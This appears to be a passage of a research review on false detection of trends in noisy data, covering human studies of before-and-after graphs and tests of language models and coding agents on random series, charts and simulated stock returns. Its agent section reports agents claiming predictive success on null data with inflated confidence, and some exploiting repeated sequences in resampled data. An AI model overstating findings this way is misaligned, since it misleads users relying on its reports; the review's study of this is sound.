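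The second sample was 46 graduate students, mostly in behaviour analysis. Nearly all had taken a course that emphasised studies of single individuals, and 72% had run such a study. They earned more than twice as much per point as the general sample, but their results were almost the same. Bishara and colleagues measured discrimination by the probability that a graph with an effect gets a more confident "yes" than a graph without one. Guessing would give 0.5. Autocorrelation reduced this probability from 0.75 to 0.67 in the general sample and from 0.77 to 0.69 among the graduate students.

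Experts with doctorates also disagree with one another. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, gave 1,024 simulated graphs to five behaviour analysts who taught the subject. On average, two experts agreed on 75% of the graphs. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%, which is unimpressive because answering "change" every time would have scored 62.5%, the share of graphs that contained an effect. The expert who detected the most effects also reported change in more than 40% of the graphs without one, and the expert with the fewest false alarms detected the fewest effects. The experts seem to have differed in how much evidence they required at least as much as in skill.

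Autocorrelation made no significant difference to these experts' false alarms. It was only 0.2, weaker than in the other experiments, and the graphs had only 8 to 15 points. A steady slope through the whole graph had a larger effect, increasing false alarms for all five experts. The behaviour in those graphs really was rising, but the rise had begun before the treatment, so the experts' mistake was to attribute it to the treatment.

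### Earlier graphs shift the threshold

A person's evidence threshold also depends on what they have seen before. Guthrie and Bishara (2025), in *When one graph judgment leads to another*, asked 91 students whether three invented drugs raised cholesterol. Each graph showed ten days before the drug and ten days after. For each drug, the students first judged 18 graphs and learned the right answer after each one. Then they judged 108 more without feedback, half of which contained a real increase. Only the mix in the first 18 differed:

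| Real increases in the first 18 graphs | Hits afterwards | False alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 9 | 78% | 26% |
| 16 | 87% | 38% |

Discrimination stayed between 0.78 and 0.81, so the early graphs had mainly shifted the threshold for reporting a change. The shift lasted through all 108 graphs and also appeared in a second experiment with 81 students, where false alarms rose from 21% to 33%.

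Lowering the threshold is reasonable when real effects are common, and these students had no feedback from which to learn that the mix had changed. But people often get no feedback in real life either. Someone whose watch correctly warned of two infections in the winter may keep treating every small rise in its readings as an infection in the spring.

*Prevalence induced concept change* (2018) found that people widen a concept when examples of it become scarce. As blue dots became rare, for example, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them and paid them to resist. In Guthrie and Bishara's experiment, by contrast, scarce effects made students more cautious. One plausible reason for the difference is the feedback, which taught the students that most of the apparent increases in a low-effect series were false. Without such feedback, a person who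 checks stable readings every day might begin to count smaller and smaller fluctuations as changes.

### Comparing averages and neglecting spread

The simplest way to judge a before-and-after graph is to estimate the two averages and subtract. Bishara and colleagues suggest that people do roughly this, which would explain why autocorrelation misleads them. In their simulations with no effect, the difference between the two averages had a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the noise was independent and 3.0 when the autocorrelation was 0.3.

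Suppose a person claims an effect whenever the averages differ by more than 2.2 points in either direction. That rule gives false alarms on about 33% of null graphs with independent noise and 46% of those with autocorrelated noise, close to the general sample's 33% and 49%. On this account, people applied the same rule to both kinds of graph and gave more false alarms on the autocorrelated ones because the accidental differences were larger.

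Guthrie and Bishara compared 275 statistical models, each with a different combination of cues, to identify the cues behind their students' answers. The difference between the averages was the most important cue in both experiments. In the first, the best model also included the jump between day 10 and day 11, the slope after the drug began and the mix of early graphs. The slope and the early mix were uninformative about whether a graph contained a real increase. In the second experiment, the best model included only the difference between the averages and the early mix.

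The students would have done better to rely on the averages alone. In graphs with independent noise, a real increase was 15, and the readings' standard deviation of 10 gave the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of 4.5. Reporting an increase whenever that difference exceeded 7.5 would have caught 95% of real increases, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The students, who had seen examples of the increase without noise, caught 82%, with a false alarm rate of 25%. When the readings zigzagged from day to day, errors cancelled out and the averages became almost perfectly informative, but the students' discrimination got slightly worse, probably because the jagged line made the averages harder to see.

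The best model in each experiment did not include the spread of the readings. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people ignored the spread, because most of the graphs had similar amounts of noise and checking it would have helped little. The second experiment included some graphs with independent noise about one and a half times as large. A careful judge would require a larger difference in those graphs, but false alarms rose from 25% to 32%. Bishara and colleagues also cite research by Obrecht and others in which people comparing two sets of numbers, such as ratings of two products, gave far more weight to the difference between the averages than to the spread or the number of ratings.

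A graph's appearance can affect how people read it even when the noise is the same. Lanovaz and Hranchuk made some graphs look noisier by adding 4 to every reading instead of 10, which changed the scale of the vertical axis but not the noise. Three of the five experts gave more false alarms on those graphs.

All of these people were looking at graphs, but a person who types readings into a chatbot often has only a list. Guthrie and Bishara expect that people would notice slopes less in text, which would have helped here, but that they might also use the averages less.

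### Decline needs less evidence than improvement

People also need less evidence to conclude that something has lastingly worsened than that it has lastingly improved. *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*, by Jacobs, reports on ten studies by Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein of the University of Chicago. In one, 239 people read eight scenarios and said how many signs would convince them of a lasting change. They required fewer bad performances to say a good athlete was in "official decline" than good performances to say a poor athlete was "officially improving".

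In another study, which is closer to reading data, O'Brien and Klein showed 500 people an ambiguous graph that supposedly recorded the American economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. They told half the group that it showed gradual improvement and the other half that it showed gradual decline. Everyone then rated whether the line was a clear trend or just noise. The group told that it showed decline was more inclined to see a clear trend.

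Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes a similar asymmetry that the pair found in judgments of character. People wanted more evidence to conclude that someone had become better than to conclude that someone had become worse.

These results don't give a false alarm rate, because the scenarios and the economic graph had no correct answer. People may be too quick to see decline, too slow to see improvement, or both. The harm from missing a decline could justify a lower threshold in some of the scenarios, but hardly for the economic graph, where the events were long past and nobody had to act on them. For heart rates, the asymmetry suggests that people would accept "your fitness is declining" after a rise of 2 beats more readily than "your fitness is improving" after a fall of 2.

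People sometimes dismiss improvements for reasons unrelated to noise. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports fourteen experiments with more than 10,000 adults, who tended to dismiss a wrongdoer's real progress when it fell short of complete reform. They took the shortfall as a sign that the wrongdoer was not serious about changing. Because they could already see the progress, a better chart would not correct this.

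### Training and better displays

Ordinary training has a poor record of preventing these misreadings. The students in Matyas and Greenwood's study were taking a course in the method they misused. Bishara and colleagues' graduate students had relevant training and practiced on 40 graphs with feedback, but autocorrelation still misled them. Everyone in that experiment got the practice, which may have hidden some benefit of the earlier training. But Bishara and colleagues also cite two older studies in which experience with such graphs made little or no difference, and a later one with more encouraging results.

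Feedback made the graduate students' estimates of their own skill more accurate. Before the practice graphs, they expected to get 80% right. They got 69%, and at the end they estimated 65%. This is useful even if their judgment of the graphs stayed the same, because people who know they are often wrong have a reason to run a test.

Practice can also do harm if the examples are unrepresentative. Guthrie and Bishara's 18 feedback graphs were in effect a short training course, and graphs with many real increases led to twice as many false alarms as graphs with hardly any. Textbook examples and published graphs mostly show treatments that worked, so learning from them could similarly lower a student's threshold for seeing a change. Lanovaz and Hranchuk recommend training on simulated graphs with known answers until the trainee's error rate on new graphs is acceptably low.

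Drawing lines on the graph seems to work better than judging it by eye. Lanovaz and Hranchuk describe a 2003 study by Fisher and colleagues in which unaided raters were right about only 55% of simulated graphs, and a visual aid raised this considerably. The aid uses two lines to extend the average and the slope of the "before" readings across the "after" period, and the user counts how many later points lie beyond both. A stricter version moves the lines by a quarter of a standard deviation and, for an expected increase, requires all of five later points, or eight of ten, to lie above them. When a computer applied the stricter version to the 1,024 graphs, it was right 73% of the time, more often than three of the five experts and about as often as the other two.

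Two machine-learning programs scored 77% and 81% on the same graphs. They used the average, spread and slope of each period, which included the information about noise that people tend to neglect. They also had the advantage of training on 96,000 graphs from the same simulator, and they might do less well on real records.

Control charts should help for a similar reason, since their limits make the spread visible. A calculation for Guthrie and Bishara's graphs with independent noise shows the likely benefit. If the limits lie exactly three standard deviations from the "before" average, at least one of the ten later readings will cross the upper limit in 50% of graphs with a real increase and about 1% of graphs without one. The students reported an increase in 82% and 25% of these graphs, respectively. A reader who followed the chart would therefore raise far fewer false alarms but miss many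 more real increases, although d′ would rise from about 1.6 to 2.2. Rules about runs of readings on one side of the average would catch some of the missed increases but raise more false alarms.

A graph's caption can state the difference between the averages and its uncertainty. For the same graphs, the 95% margin on the difference is about 9 points, so the caption could read "up 6, give or take 9". Readers would then not have to estimate the averages or the spread by eye, but people who overlook the scatter in a graph may overlook "give or take 9" as well.

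## Models that describe numbers and charts directly

The most direct test of a language model so far uses the kind of before-and-after graph that behaviour analysts judge by eye. *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs*, a paper presented in April 2026, tested Anthropic's language model, Claude, on 80 simulated graphs. Claude reported an effect in 93% of the graphs that contained one and in 33% of those that didn't.

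These rates give a d′ of about 1.9, compared with about 1.6 for Guthrie and Bishara's students, although the two sets of graphs may not have been equally hard. So Claude probably distinguished real effects from noise about as well as people do, with a similarly low evidence threshold. With the same d′, a stricter threshold could have kept false alarms to 5%, but Claude would then have caught only about 61% of the real effects.

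The 33% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. If half of the 80 graphs showed no effect, it represents 13 false alarms in 40 graphs, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 48%. A rate of 33% would still be a serious problem in everyday use, where real changes are less common than in a test. If one series in ten contained a real change, a model with Claude's rates would be wrong about three-quarters of the time when it reported one.

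Claude identified the length of each phase and the presence of trends with at least 85% accuracy, so misreading the graphs was probably not the main problem. Claude did worse when the readings were highly variable or already had a trend, and trends also misled the experts in Lanovaz and Hranchuk's study. The abstract doesn't include the version of Claude, so the result can't be compared with those of newer models.

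Each of these graphs contained a whole series of readings, but someone who asks a chatbot about weekly averages of 60 and 62 supplies only two numbers. No published test seems to measure how often models claim a change from two or three noisy readings. The closest experiment used sets of five numbers that were not measurements.

### Finding rules in random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain 724 series of whole numbers. *Idola tribus*, or "idols of the tribe", is Francis Bacon's term for errors rooted in human nature, including supposing more order in the world than there is. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time, and 100 were random numbers between 1 and 99. The models saw the first five numbers of each series, followed by three dots, and had to "explain the regularity" in one sentence.

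All five models explained every series that rose by equal steps. They also explained most of the random ones, usually with a rule that didn't fit. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, OpenAI's o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. That rule correctly gives 74 after 54 (45 + 29), but it then gives 18 (47 − 29) instead of 24.

Another copy of o3 graded the answers. For the random series, an answer counted as a success if it either gave a rule that fitted all five numbers or described the series as random. Success rates ranged from 0% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3, and averaged 26.8%. Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the test, adding to the prompt that the models could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The average rose to 78.0%.

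These success rates understate the false alarms. o3 called the series random in only 28 of its 52 successes, and in the other 24 it gave a rule that happened to fit. A rule that fits null data by luck is still a false alarm, so the table counts every answer that did not call the series random as one. The counts are approximate because the grader could also classify a statement of randomness as a "correct explanation".

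| Model | Rules claimed for 100 random series, first prompt | Of these, rules that fitted | Rules claimed when "random" was allowed | Of these, rules that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| o3 | 72 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

On this count, the average false alarm rate fell from 87% to 24%. Gemini's success rate barely changed, from 31% to 30%. It improved slightly by calling 30 series random instead of 17, but the rules it still proposed no longer fitted.

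A rule that fits can be persuasive. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the second and fourth rise by 24. This is correct, but a rule of this kind has two starting numbers and two steps, so it can fit any four numbers. The only coincidence is that the fifth number also fits, because 86 − 59 equals 59 − 32. Three random numbers between 1 and 99 are evenly spaced in this way only about once in 200 tries, but o3 could have used many other kinds of rule, which makes it more likely that at least one would fit. A fourth-degree polynomial, for example, can pass exactly through any five numbers.

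### What the random numbers reveal about noise

The first prompt accounts for many of these false alarms. Asking someone to explain "the regularity" implies that there is one, and the three dots suggest that it continues. A person who saw this question in a puzzle book would also look for a rule. The second prompt has the opposite weakness, because it supplies the correct answer for the random series. A neutral question, such as whether the numbers follow any pattern, might have given a rate between the two. The first prompt is still worth testing, since people often ask why their heart rate is going up without first asking whether it is.

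Allowing the answer "random" did not make the models dismiss clear patterns. Average success stayed at 100% on the series with equal steps and rose slightly on the other two kinds of fully regular series. Ishikawa and colleagues also tested nearly regular series, which they made by changing one number in a regular series by 1. For example, they changed 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, where the gaps grow by 1 each time, to 4, 8, 11, 16, 22. None of the models called any of these nearly regular series random under the first prompt. Under the second, o4-mini did so for 59% of the series with growing gaps and 31% of those with equal steps.

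The study counts these answers as successes because a nearly regular series has no exact rule. If the numbers were readings with an error of about 1, the same answers would be misses, because the series is rising. The extra sentence therefore seems to have raised o4-mini's threshold for claiming a pattern, which reduced its false alarms but made it dismiss some patterns that a single small error had disturbed.

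Scoring on the nearly regular series also differs from what noisy measurements would require. When o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as rising by 8 each time, its answer was marked wrong because that rule gives 33 as the last number. When o4-mini described 6, 14, 23, 30, 38 as a repeating cycle of adding 8, 9 and 7, its answer was marked right. If the numbers were noisy readings, o3's answer would be better because it found the trend and ignored the error, while o4-mini's cycle treats a single error of 1 as part of the pattern.

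The same problem affects the 100 series that always rose, but by random steps of between 1 and 10. An ideal answer would be that the numbers rise by irregular amounts. But calling them random counted as a success, so a model could score highly on these series even if it missed the rise.

When o3 graded its own 100 answers on the random series, it accepted only 52. Ishikawa and colleagues take this as evidence that o3 states rules even when it recognises them as wrong. But o3 graded the answers separately, after being given each finished rule and told how the series was made. Checking a proposed rule against five numbers is much easier than finding one, so the result shows that o3 could have caught many of its errors with a further check, but not that it recognised them when it answered.

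Ishikawa and colleagues compared the grader's marks with their own on only 21 descriptions, and the marks differed once on whether an explanation was acceptable. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but grading errors at this rate are unlikely to explain the large effect of the second prompt.

All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on later ones. The three that reasoned in steps before answering did better than the other two under the first prompt, so later reasoning models might do better than these. The figures are most useful as a measure of how much the wording of a question can matter.

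### Newer models and weak evidence

Models released since then still make a related mistake with words. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 100 people on each of three tasks, none of which involved repeated measurements. In one task, people and models read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another. For each community, 69% of the statements were favourable. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked from the smaller community 46% of the time, while the models did so 15% of the time on average.

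Mai and colleagues treat a rate below 50% as evidence of an imagined link between the larger group and good behaviour. But the task required a choice, and they excluded replies that did not make one. They would therefore have excluded the answer "there is no difference between them", which is arguably the best reply.

There is also a small statistical reason to prefer the larger community. A standard way to estimate a proportion from limited evidence, starting with no opinion about it, is

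estimated proportion = (favourable statements + 1) ÷ (all statements + 2)

This gives 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. A careful judge forced to choose using this estimate would pick the larger community every time, without imagining any link.

In a more convincing control experiment, the larger community had a slightly worse record, with 16 favourable statements out of 24 against 9 out of 13 for the smaller one. The same formula gave the smaller one a higher score, 66.7% to 65.4%, but GPT-5.2 picked it only 31% of the time. The model may be biased towards whatever the text mentions more often, although a strong preference for the better-known option could produce the same choice.

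The third task is closer to over-interpreting a small rise. Participants read two stories containing a suggestive coincidence, such as a surge in a colleague's emails before a promotion decision, and rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

Comparing three versions of the stories tests separately whether a model can tell strong evidence from weak and how much evidence it needs to infer a connection. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection, 6.24 when the evidence was ambiguous and 6.98 when records confirmed the connection. It ranked the three versions correctly but rated ambiguous evidence nearly as highly as a confirmed connection. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average rating, but it was still 11% above the human average.

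### Minor movements in chart summaries

For *ChartInsighter*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 summarize 20 line charts of real data. The models received each chart's data table and written specification instead of a picture. Four of the researchers searched the 80 summaries for errors and found 199 in 1,083 sentences.

Wrong directions and omitted details were the largest categories, with 44 errors each. Two smaller categories resemble invented trends. Summaries used a word such as "significant" for a minor movement in 18 cases (9.1% of the errors) and described a cycle where there was none in 7 (3.5%). Together these amount to about one error in every 43 sentences, but this low rate is not reassuring because the two categories don't cover every invented trend.

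Wang and colleagues judged the size of a movement against the other movements in the chart, so the largest swing in a chart of pure noise could pass as significant. This standard can also miss real changes, since a small but real recovery in sales might look minor next to the crash before it.

The ten morning heart rates used earlier to calculate control limits were 60, 62, 59, 61, 63, 60, 58, 61, 62 and 59, all well inside the limits. A summary could state that the rate climbed from 59 to 63, dropped to 58 and then recovered to 62. None of this standard's error categories would clearly apply to that summary, even though the underlying rate may never have changed.

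Some of the scoring encourages such stories. The category for omitted details includes summaries that give the overall trend but leave out "key fluctuations and turning points". Readers of a share-price chart may well want these, but a model could lose marks for leaving out small rises and falls that looked like noise. Wang and colleagues recorded more than twice as many omissions as exaggerated movements.

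The paper's summary system, also called ChartInsighter, has the same problem. It cuts a series into pieces at its prominent peaks and troughs, merges neighbouring pieces that vary little, and calculates statistics for each piece. A language model then describes the results. Cutting at peaks and troughs tends to produce pieces that rise or fall, even in noise. A later step partly compensates by having the model reconsider words such as "significant" in light of the whole series.

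On a larger set of 75 charts, the system made 0.14 errors per sentence, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4 alone. Given how Wang and colleagues defined errors, this is good evidence that the system misreads charts less often, but weak evidence that it invents fewer trends. When a chart had no expert summary, participants created the reference summary by editing a language model's draft. A model's habit of describing small movements could therefore have remained in summaries that other researchers may use as a standard.

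### What benchmarks accept as a correct trend

Newer tests of time-series description cover more skills, but most of their questions can be answered from the numbers alone. *Evaluating LLMs’ Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 18 tasks. Models had to find the highest and lowest values, calculate averages and sums, compare values at different times, and fill in or forecast missing ones. Reasoning models did better on the complex tasks, and accuracy fell when a task concerned only part of a series.

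That last finding matters for weekly comparisons because a model has to select the right seven days before it can average them. But once it has both averages, the model only has to say which week's average is higher in a comparison task, so the correct answer is the same whether the averages are 60 and 62 or 60 and 80.

Longer reports leave more room for claims that go beyond the numbers. In *Systematic Multi-Aspect Evaluation of Time Series-Based Report Generation*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) had models from four families write financial reports on four stock indices and two artificial series. They assessed the reports' language and the sources of their content, and also used human experts and automated scores. The models, especially the larger ones, could write high-quality reports, but they still needed human oversight and could make errors in reasoning about time. A sentence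 about "renewed momentum" after three days of rising prices could meet all of these standards and still describe a chance movement.

Artificial series offer a way out if researchers use their knowledge of what produced the numbers when they mark the answers. Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, generated 200 series with a standard model of a quantity that keeps returning to its mean:

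next value = previous value + κ × (mean − previous value) + random shock

Here κ is the fraction of its distance to the mean that the series closes at each step. Every series started at 0, so a series with a mean of 10 really does climb at first and then hovers around 10, while a series with a mean of 0 has no lasting change.

Boileau and colleagues took the correct trend from a smoothed version of each series. Smoothing removes quick jumps but keeps slow drift, and a small κ produces a lot of drift. At κ = 0.05, the autocorrelation is 0.95, the same value that made simulated health readings wander instead of zigzagging. A smoothed series like this could end well above its starting point even though its mean was 0 throughout. The reference answer would then be "increasing", and a model that called the series noise would be marked wrong.

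A larger model, Mistral's Pixtral Large, wrote three sentences about each series, covering the trend, the amount of noise, and the highest and lowest points. Its trend sentences agreed with the smoothed series 93% of the time. Boileau and colleagues judged most of the few disagreements to be acceptable ambiguity, because a series with large fluctuations could reasonably be described as "increasing" or as having "no clear trend", and they kept these cases. That is sensible for teaching a model to describe the shape of a line, but anyone counting invented trends needs to treat the two answers as different.

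In their sample description, Pixtral Large reported an increase at first and a general decrease towards the end, then described the noise as high. The prompt called for the trend and the noise in separate sentences, but not for a comparison of their sizes. A model could therefore describe both well without using one description to qualify the other.

Two much smaller models then learned from 180 of these descriptions. Before training, they matched the reference trend in 80% and 60% of tests. Afterwards, both matched it in all 20 test series. Boileau and colleagues suggest wearable devices as one use for such models. A watch model trained on these labels could accurately state which way a smoothed heart rate had moved but have no basis for deciding whether the movement was real.

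### Expected patterns and stated noise

Expectations can also lead a model to misdescribe a chart it is able to read. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) of the software company Posit tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on plots of two quantities. With neutral labels such as x and y, the models described 85% to 100% of the plots correctly. Altman and Couch then secretly altered well-known datasets. In one, larger diamonds were cheaper, but the models never reported this and instead described the usual rise in price with size.

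Each plot contained a real relationship that the models got wrong, so these errors are not invented trends in the strict sense. The plots also compared quantities with each other instead of following one over time. But the same tendency could be harmful when readings are noisy. A model that associates exercise with a lower resting heart rate could easily attribute a fall of 2 beats per minute to exercise, and the readings would not contradict that interpretation as the diamond prices did.

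When Altman and Couch asked the models to write a note about the visual pattern alone before interpreting it, accuracy rose to 92% on invented datasets that were new to the models and went against common expectations. Accuracy did not improve on altered versions of well-known datasets. In another attempt, a separate copy of the model described the plot without the background information. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model often doubted or ignored them.

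Models do take noise into account in at least one setting, when they are told that readings are noisy and asked what to measure next. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave three models seven rounds of past measurements on a set of candidates and had them choose four more, each on either a new candidate or one already measured. Each model received 30 such histories in three versions: readings described as noisy, readings described as exact, and exact readings with no description.

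The models repeated measurements much more often when the prompt described the readings as noisy. This is reasonable, since a second reading helps to show whether a high first one was luck. But even when the readings were exact, so that repeating them could add no information, between about a quarter and more than half of the models' choices were repeats. Stating in the prompt that the readings were exact made no detectable difference.

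So a model can behave as if one noisy reading is weak evidence, and can even check more than it should. However, *Explore or Confirm?* scored how models chose the next measurement. When someone asks for a comment on last week's heart rate, the model has no measurement to choose and usually no description of the noise.

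## Agents that run the statistics and still report an effect

An agent that can run code can calculate how noisy a set of readings is, fit a slope and run a significance test in seconds. But it also chooses which analyses to try and how strong a result must be before it reports an effect. Either choice can lead it to report an effect that isn't real, even when every calculation is correct.

The clearest measurements come from finance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents simulated monthly returns on an investment and asked them to find a way to forecast them. When nothing in the data could forecast the returns, the agents still reported success in 16% to 44% of cases.

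### Searching for a predictor

Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight other series that might help predict the next month's return. It wrote and ran its own Python code, using up to 40 tool calls, to try to build a model that would beat the historical mean, the average of all returns so far. The agent finished with one of three verdicts: its model would beat the mean, its model would not, or it had found nothing to predict. The instructions allowed for failure and let the agent decide how much evidence to require.

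Liu generated the returns with a simple equation:

next month's return = average return + β × this month's value of the predictor + random shock

In 110 null datasets, β was 0 and none of the eight series had any connection with later returns. In the other 240, one of the eight weakly predicted later returns. The effect was strongest in 80 datasets, where the predictor explained 1% of the variance in returns, a correlation of 0.1. Over 700 months, a correlation of that size is typically about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so a careful analyst could often find it. The seven decoys had autocorrelations between 0.3 and 0.99, so some drifted slowly and could easily line up with the returns by chance.

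For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same datasets. It checks the eight series and the average return over the past 12 months, using standard errors that allow for autocorrelation, and then corrects for running nine tests. For deciding whether anything passes, the correction works like Bonferroni's, so the smallest p-value has to be below 5% ÷ 9, or about 0.56%.

| | False alarms (110 null datasets) | Hits (80 datasets with the strongest predictor) |
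|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Corrected test | 8% | 56% |

The first three agents run on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the fourth runs on a smaller model that anyone can download. All four raised significantly more false alarms than the test did. The test's false alarm rate was 8%, or about nine datasets, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%.

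The agents reported false effects less often than uncorrected testing would have. In 80 of the null datasets, Liu also recorded whether the best of the eight series passed an ordinary 5% test with no correction, and it did in 51% of them. An agent that tried each series once and reported success whenever one looked significant would have been wrong about half the time. On the same 80 datasets, Opus was wrong in 36%, Sol in 16% and Terra in 42%. These agents presumably made some allowance for the number of things they had tried, but too little to match the corrected test.

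### Why more hits did not mean better discrimination

Opus and Terra found real predictors more often than the test did, but their false alarms suggest that they accepted weaker evidence. The d′ scores, which measure discrimination, support this. On the 80 null datasets and the 80 with the strongest predictor, Sol and Terra both score about 1.2, even though Terra had far more hits. Opus scores 1.0. Qwen scores only 0.1 because it reported success almost as often on the null datasets as on those with a real predictor.

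To compare an agent fairly with the test, Liu loosened the test until its false alarm rate matched the agent's, then counted the test's hits. Terra's false alarm rate on the 80 null datasets was 42%. A test with that rate finds the strongest predictor in about 87% of datasets by one calculation and 73% by another. Terra found it in 84%.

The two calculations differ because the null datasets that the agents received were unusually misleading. The best series passed the uncorrected 5% test in 51% of them, compared with 39% of a much larger set of simulated null datasets. The first calculation sets the test's threshold on the larger set, which is a little unfair to the agents because their own false alarms came from harder data. The second calculation is fairer but less precise. It uses the agents' own datasets, where the test needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 42% and so gets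 fewer hits.

| Agent | Hits compared with an equally permissive test, larger simulated set | Same comparison, agents' own datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | −10 points (−21 to 2) | +6 (−6 to 14) |
| Sol | −10 (−23 to 8) | −1 (−15 to 12) |
| Terra | −3 (−13 to 7) | +11 (−2 to 24) |
| Qwen | −42 (−53 to −29) | −26 (−45 to −10) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Every interval for the commercial agents includes zero, so they may have been somewhat better or somewhat worse than the test at telling signal from noise. Qwen was clearly worse. The extra hits also had little practical value. With the strongest predictor, using a commercial agent's model after a positive verdict and the historical mean otherwise would have improved on the mean by less than following the corrected test would have.

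The test had an advantage because at most one of the eight series mattered and its effect was a straight line, which is exactly what the test looked for. An agent that can try curves and combinations might do relatively better on data that contain them.

### The agents' own standard of evidence

Liu had not asked for a 5% false alarm rate, so the agents broke no instruction. An agent could even defend a low threshold. The question was whether a forecast would beat the mean, and someone who thinks this more likely than not could reasonably answer yes. The verdicts fit that standard. Each agent also stated a probability that its model would win, and in 3,990 runs with the commercial models the verdict was positive exactly when the probability was at least 50%. (The agents may also have picked a probability to suit a verdict they had already reached.)

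But the probabilities were too high. Liu tried the agents' models on 360 further months that the agents had never seen:

| Agent | Average stated chance of winning, after a positive verdict | How often the model won |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen | 54% | 8% |

Even a model built on a real but weak predictor can lose over 360 months, but a good probability would have allowed for that. So the agents claimed success too readily, even if the claim meant only that success was more likely than not. Among models that an agent expected to win, a higher stated probability also did little to identify the ones that did.

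### One sentence about the threshold

Liu then added a sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. Liu did not specify which test to use.

| Agent | False alarms without the rule | With the rule | Hits without the rule | With the rule |
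|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

For this comparison, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime. Their figures therefore differ slightly from the earlier ones. Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null data changed from success to no success, and none changed the other way.

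One sentence reduced false alarms impressively, but it also reduced hits, for two different reasons. Most of Opus's loss is what a stricter threshold would normally cause. A corrected test with the same false alarm rate as Opus would have found about 39% of the strongest predictors, and Opus found 45%. Sol and Terra lost more hits than a stricter threshold would explain. A test with a false alarm rate of only 1% would still have found about 25% of the strongest predictors, while Terra found 15% and Sol found 6%, which puts Sol close to the model that always answers "no real change".

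Which instruction is better depends on how common real effects are. If one dataset in ten contained a predictor of the strongest kind, about one in five of Opus's positive verdicts would be correct without the rule, and nearly two in three with it. Someone who can easily check each lead might still prefer the instruction without the rule, because it misses fewer real effects. The rule also may not hold false alarms to 5%. Opus raised three in 110 datasets, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 8%.

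### Verdicts that changed with the wording or the run

In another experiment, Liu left the threshold unchanged and added a sentence about earlier research, telling the agent either that prior studies indicated a genuine signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work. Each commercial agent analysed the same 160 datasets with each sentence and with neither. Opus reported success in 32% of datasets after the sceptical sentence, 46% with no sentence and 61% after the optimistic one. In the same order, the rates were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra.

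Some shift in the agents' conclusions is legitimate, because an analyst needs less new evidence to believe in a signal that reliable studies have already found. Guthrie and Bishara's students similarly lowered their thresholds after seeing many real increases. But the agents had no way to check the sentence, and the optimistic version also increased false alarms on null data. Someone who introduces a set of heart rates with "my doctor thinks I'm getting less fit" may be giving a model a similar sentence.

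This experiment used an earlier, less clean set of simulations. Liu built them by resampling a limited pool of past returns, so some sequences recurred, and a few of the agents' models exploited the repeats. Terra did this most often after the neutral and optimistic sentences. When Liu counted every such run in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical rates shrank from 53 points to 42, which is still very large.

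The verdicts also varied between runs with the same prompt. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the main datasets, half of them null. Opus gave the same verdict all three times on 80% of the null datasets and 85% of those with a predictor. Terra did so on 70% of each. Qwen did so on 45% of the null datasets and 15% of the others, or 30% overall, which is only slightly above the 25% expected from three fair coin tosses. A user who asks for a verdict once cannot tell whether another run would give the opposite one.

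### From predictors to trends

Liu's figures don't measure how often an agent would invent a trend from two readings. The agents searched eight candidate series for one that could forecast a ninth, and much of the risk of a false alarm came from the number of things they could try. Someone who asks about weekly heart rates of 60 and 62 gives the agent only one comparison. Having less to search should reduce false alarms, but the agent also has far less data from which to estimate the noise. The rate could be higher or lower than Opus's 34%.

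The experiment is closer to a request such as "look through my health data and tell me what has changed", where an agent can compare dozens of measures over any period. It also shows that a capable agent with every statistical tool available but no instruction about evidence may set a low threshold for reporting a change. That result comes from four agents with one set of tools and one kind of data.

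### Searching and judging on the same data

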